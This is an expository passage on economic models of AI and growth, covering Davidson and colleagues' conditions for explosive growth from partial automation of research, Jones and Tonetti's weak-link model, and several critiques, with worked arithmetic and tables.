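Evidence is mixed on whether AI narrows or broadens scientific research. Hao and colleagues (2026, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues) found that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, and that the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, which would make its effect on output look larger than it is. Hill and Stein (2026) found that AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, increased research on proteins whose structure was previously unknown. The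 effect may depend on whether AI works best on familiar subjects, which would narrow research, or supplies missing information, which would broaden it.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a different division of work, in which AI condenses existing knowledge and people turn the result into new ideas. People run short of material when there is too little condensed knowledge and are overwhelmed when there is too much. In the model, faster AI progress lowers research productivity in a middle range, because AI filters out information that would have proved useful.

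Faster AI progress still raises long-run growth in this model. The amount of knowledge that people have to absorb stays manageable only if AI improves as fast as knowledge accumulates. If AI improves at a rate m, and knowledge grows ν times as fast as technology, then

long-run growth of technology = m/ν.

The number of researchers can stay constant because AI progress plays the role that population growth plays in the semi-endogenous model. But Mi and colleagues assume that AI keeps improving at a steady rate, without explaining why. They also assume that only people can have fundamentally new ideas, which is hard to reconcile with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

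## An economy in which AI does research and ordinary work

An AI laboratory has to share a limited number of chips among its programs, but the economy as a whole can build more chips. In a Malthusian economy, higher output led to more people, and so to more researchers. Higher output no longer increases the population, but it still pays for more machines. If machines can do research, higher output can again lead to more researchers.

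### Income that buys researchers

Suppose machines could do every task, both in research and in ordinary work. Let K be the number of machines and A the output of each, so Y = AK. If people invest a fixed share i of output in new machines, and a fraction δ of the old ones wears out each year, then

growth of K = iA − δ.

Better technology lets the same rate of saving buy more machines. Suppose investment at first adds 8% a year to the stock of machines and 5% wear out, so the stock grows at 3%. Once the technology level A doubles, investment adds 16% and the stock grows at 11%. If A doubles again, the stock grows at 27%.

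The researchers are machines too, so R grows at the same rates. The growth of A tends toward λ/β times the growth of R, so it also keeps rising, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. No value of β prevents this, though a high one delays it. With a fixed number of chips, by contrast, software progress accelerates only if β is below λ.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. Growth could explode if machines took over all the tasks in producing both goods and ideas, but a few tasks left to people might hold growth back. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argued that AI could plausibly bring explosive growth, meaning at least 30% a year, this century.

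Economists in this debate mostly accept that complete automation would make growth explode. They disagree about how fast the economy would grow while people still did some of the work.

### Partial automation in several fields

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, argue that growth can become explosive long before machines do all the work. Their model separates software research, chip research, research on other technology, and the production of ordinary goods and services. Better software and chips make AI labor more abundant in all four, and higher output funds more chips.

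A simplified version of their condition follows from the growth rules. AI labor equals software efficiency times computing per dollar times spending on chips. Let m be its growth rate. Suppose programs do a fraction f of the tasks in a research field, and doubling AI labor multiplies research effort there by 2^f. If the number of people is constant, effort grows at fm. If λ = 1 as well, technology in that field grows at fm/β.

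Davidson and colleagues set β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy in general. The three parts of AI labor therefore grow as follows:

- software efficiency: f(software) × m
- computing per dollar: f(chips) × m / 0.2
- money for chips: f(other research) × m / 3.1 + f(production) × m

Together these rates must make up m. If they come to more than m, AI labor produces more growth than it needs to sustain itself, and growth accelerates. The condition is

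f(software) + 5 f(chips) + 0.32 f(other research) + f(production) > 1.

Automating 1% of chip research has as much effect as automating 5% of software research, because chips are much easier to keep improving.

| What programs automate | Share of tasks above which growth accelerates |
|---|---|
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software and chip research equally | 17% |
| Other research and production equally | 76% |
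| All four equally | 14% |
| Software research only | 100% |

The first two thresholds are easy to check, since 5 × 20% is 100% and 17% + 5 × 17% is 102%. This version leaves out ordinary machines and buildings. Including them would lower the thresholds that involve production.

The 20% threshold for chips is only as reliable as the β of 0.2, which comes from measuring progress by the number of transistors. If progress is measured by a chip's usefulness instead, β could be 0.4, which would raise the threshold to 40%. Engineers have used computers to lay out and test chips for decades, and this may already amount to more than 20% of the work, yet chip progress did not explode. One could answer that the old design programs were not AI labor, because running more copies of them did not produce more ideas.

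In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that programs do all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified condition, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.02 + 0.05, or 1.32. Software research contributes 1, which is just enough to reach the threshold, and automating 5% of chip research contributes 0.25, which is most of the excess.

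The result therefore depends on what happens in AI laboratories. If computing for experiments makes up two thirds of software research, as in Ho and Whitfill's middle case, the same arithmetic gives no acceleration. AI programs do not yet do all software research, and Anthropic estimates that Claude leads only about a quarter of the company's work. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, as Ord argues, growth could become very fast but not infinite.

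### A chain limited by its slowest tasks

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals, called O-rings, had become brittle in the cold. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the accident helped inspire Kremer, the author of the population model, to develop a theory of production in which one bad part can ruin the whole. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the similar idea of weak links to automation.

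How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks and written as ε. At ε = 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task is enough to make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If a share s of all spending goes to certain tasks, and machines become infinitely good at them, total output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε)).

Suppose a product takes 20 equally costly tasks and machines become infinitely good at 17 of them. The share s is then 0.85, and with ε = 0.3 output rises only 2.25-fold because the other three tasks limit it.

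The table applies the formula to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and to all the work a person could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third. Unlike their calculation, the last column assumes that the replaced workers move into the remaining human jobs and do them equally well.

| Elasticity ε | Infinite software | Infinite cognitive work | The same, if the workers move |
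|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 368% |

Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a 19% gain from automating half of all inputs. The formula gives the same figure for ε = 0.2. These numbers are much smaller than most people would guess, but the last column shows that this is partly because they assume the replaced workers stay idle. Many office workers could not quickly become good electricians or nurses, so the actual gain over a decade or two probably lies between the last two columns.

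Weak links also make adding programs different from adding people. Additional people can go wherever workers are scarce, including into nursing and construction, while programs that can only do research relieve only the shortage of researchers.

One piece of evidence for a low ε is that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computers became cheaper. If computing could easily replace other work, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it. Studies of how easily machines in general replace workers typically find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for ε because they include companies' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise.

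### If automation had stopped in 1950

A company that replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the machine can do the work at the same cost gains nothing at first, but it gains later because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

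They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at this rate after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have occurred. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that almost no income went to machines, and making those tasks even cheaper would hardly have raised productivity. In reality, machines received 42% of income in 2023 because they kept taking over new tasks.

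This finding depends on estimates from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. According to its answers, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". With ε = 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost growth is still at least 57%. But if tasks were automated only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, machines need not have improved noticeably faster than people, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case.

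If the finding is right, progress in AI affects the economy mainly by letting machines do new tasks. With 42% of income going to machines and ε = 0.3, the formula implies that output would rise by only 26% if machines became infinitely good at everything they already do. Even explosive progress in software and chips would therefore have a limited effect on output unless it also produced, for example, robots that could do people's remaining jobs.

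### Slow and fast simulations

Jones and Tonetti put the two forces into one model. New ideas improve machines, the machines take over more tasks, and output rises. Society spends a fixed share of that output on finding more ideas. Weak links slow every round of this loop. The idea production function has λ = 1 and β = 3.

One simulation continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table gives results from the March 2026 version of the paper and newer results from slides that Jones presented in May.

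| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Income growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year (May: 4.7%) |
| Income growth in 2040 | Just over 2% a year | 9.6% a year (May: 13.0%) |
| Income growth in 2075 | 2.5% a year (May: 2.6%) | – |
| Income becomes infinite | After 2100, if machines can do every task | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

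In the slow simulation, income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti put this gain at 19% in an earlier version in January, and they warn that the numbers may change again.

Each simulation has three variants, which differ in what happens to the last human tasks. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow simulation, the variants look the same for about 75 years, so until then no one could tell from growth statistics which one the economy was following.

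In the third variant, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Long-run growth is then

Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the whole feedback loop. In the slow simulation Φ is 0.95, so with population growing at 1% a year the economy very gradually approaches growth of 19%. If Φ were 0.90, it would approach only 9%. If population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero in both cases, even though machines did nearly all the work. In the fast simulation Φ is 2.06, and growth explodes whether or not the population grows.

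### Easy and difficult substitution

Jones and Tonetti roughly agree with Davidson and colleagues on how hard machines are to improve. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines' productivity rises with the stock of ideas to the power 4.13 in the slow simulation and 9.96 in the fast one. Their β of 3, when measured in machine productivity instead of ideas, is therefore 3/4.13, or 0.73, in the slow simulation and 3/9.96, or 0.30, in the fast one. Both values lie within the range of 0.2 to 1 that Davidson and colleagues use for chips and software.

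They differ much more on substitution. The simple form of Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition given above assumes ε = 1. The table shows what happens to research effort if AI labor increases a thousandfold while the number of human researchers stays the same.

| Share of research tasks that programs can do | Research effort, ε = 1 | Research effort, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | × 1.4 | × 1.02 |
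| 50% | × 32 | × 1.3 |
| 95% | × 708 | × 3.6 |
| 100% | × 1,000 | × 1,000 |

With ε = 1, partial automation brings large gains, and more AI labor always adds to them. With ε = 0.3, even 95% automation yields less than a fourfold gain, and a million times as much AI labor would add almost nothing. In that case, the fixed shares in the explosion condition, such as 5% of chip research, could not sustain an explosion.

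Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if programs take over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model supports this reply. While machines' share of income is stable, automation in that model adds

(fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year) / (1 − ε)

to the growth of income per person. Workers leave the automated tasks and concentrate on those that are left, so the weak links get stronger. At the historical pace of 1.7% a year and ε = 0.3, this adds 2.4 percentage points. To add 30 points, machines would have to take over 21% of the remaining tasks every year, or 24% if ε is 0.2 and 15% if it is 0.5. Within this range, the exact value of ε matters less than the pace of automation.

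For the economy as a whole, that means automating tasks more than ten times as fast as in the past. Tadepalli estimates that the pace may already be even higher in AI research. But AI research happens largely on computers, where programs can try things quickly and cheaply, so it is a poor guide to how soon machines will look after patients or rewire houses.

Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent such a difference. Research in the model uses ordinary output as its input, so machines take over research exactly as fast as everything else. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model leaves out AI improving AI because it has only one kind of idea. Davidson and colleagues separate the sectors, but their simple simulation has to assume how much of the work in each is done by programs.

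### Whether past automation is a guide

The best argument for slow change is that earlier inventions did not speed up American growth. Income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and computers. The computing power that fits on a desk has risen roughly 100 million-fold since the early 1970s without raising the growth rate. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next of them. But none of them could do research without people, so their history is weak evidence about what would happen if AI did research entirely on its own.

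Coey doubts that values estimated from the past four decades or more will still hold with AI. If AI programs help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, β could fall and λ could rise. The model also applies each new idea to all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to direct their research at the tasks that limited them most. This objection is good because scarce tasks earn high returns and so attract inventors. It applies less to tasks that are scarce because they are hard for any machine, which may be why people still do them. Coey admits that suggesting changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

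Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the structure of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep for decades, such as running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. On this view, software that can learn many kinds of work has broken the old trend, and robots now mainly need more data, more computing and ordinary engineering. The industry data in the paper end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a break.

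This is more a forecast about robots than a criticism of the economics. Recent progress in software makes a break with the trend more likely, but it does not show how fast companies can build and install machines for physical work. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for them. He also cites radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training them because programs would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

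The programs that drive cars and read scans were each built for a single purpose, whereas the forecasts of rapid growth depend on programs that can also learn the rest of the job. Even such programs could not create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist notes, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to become one of the main constraints after human labor. A shortage of energy would slow the growth of an AI workforce much as a shortage of land slowed population growth in a Malthusian economy.
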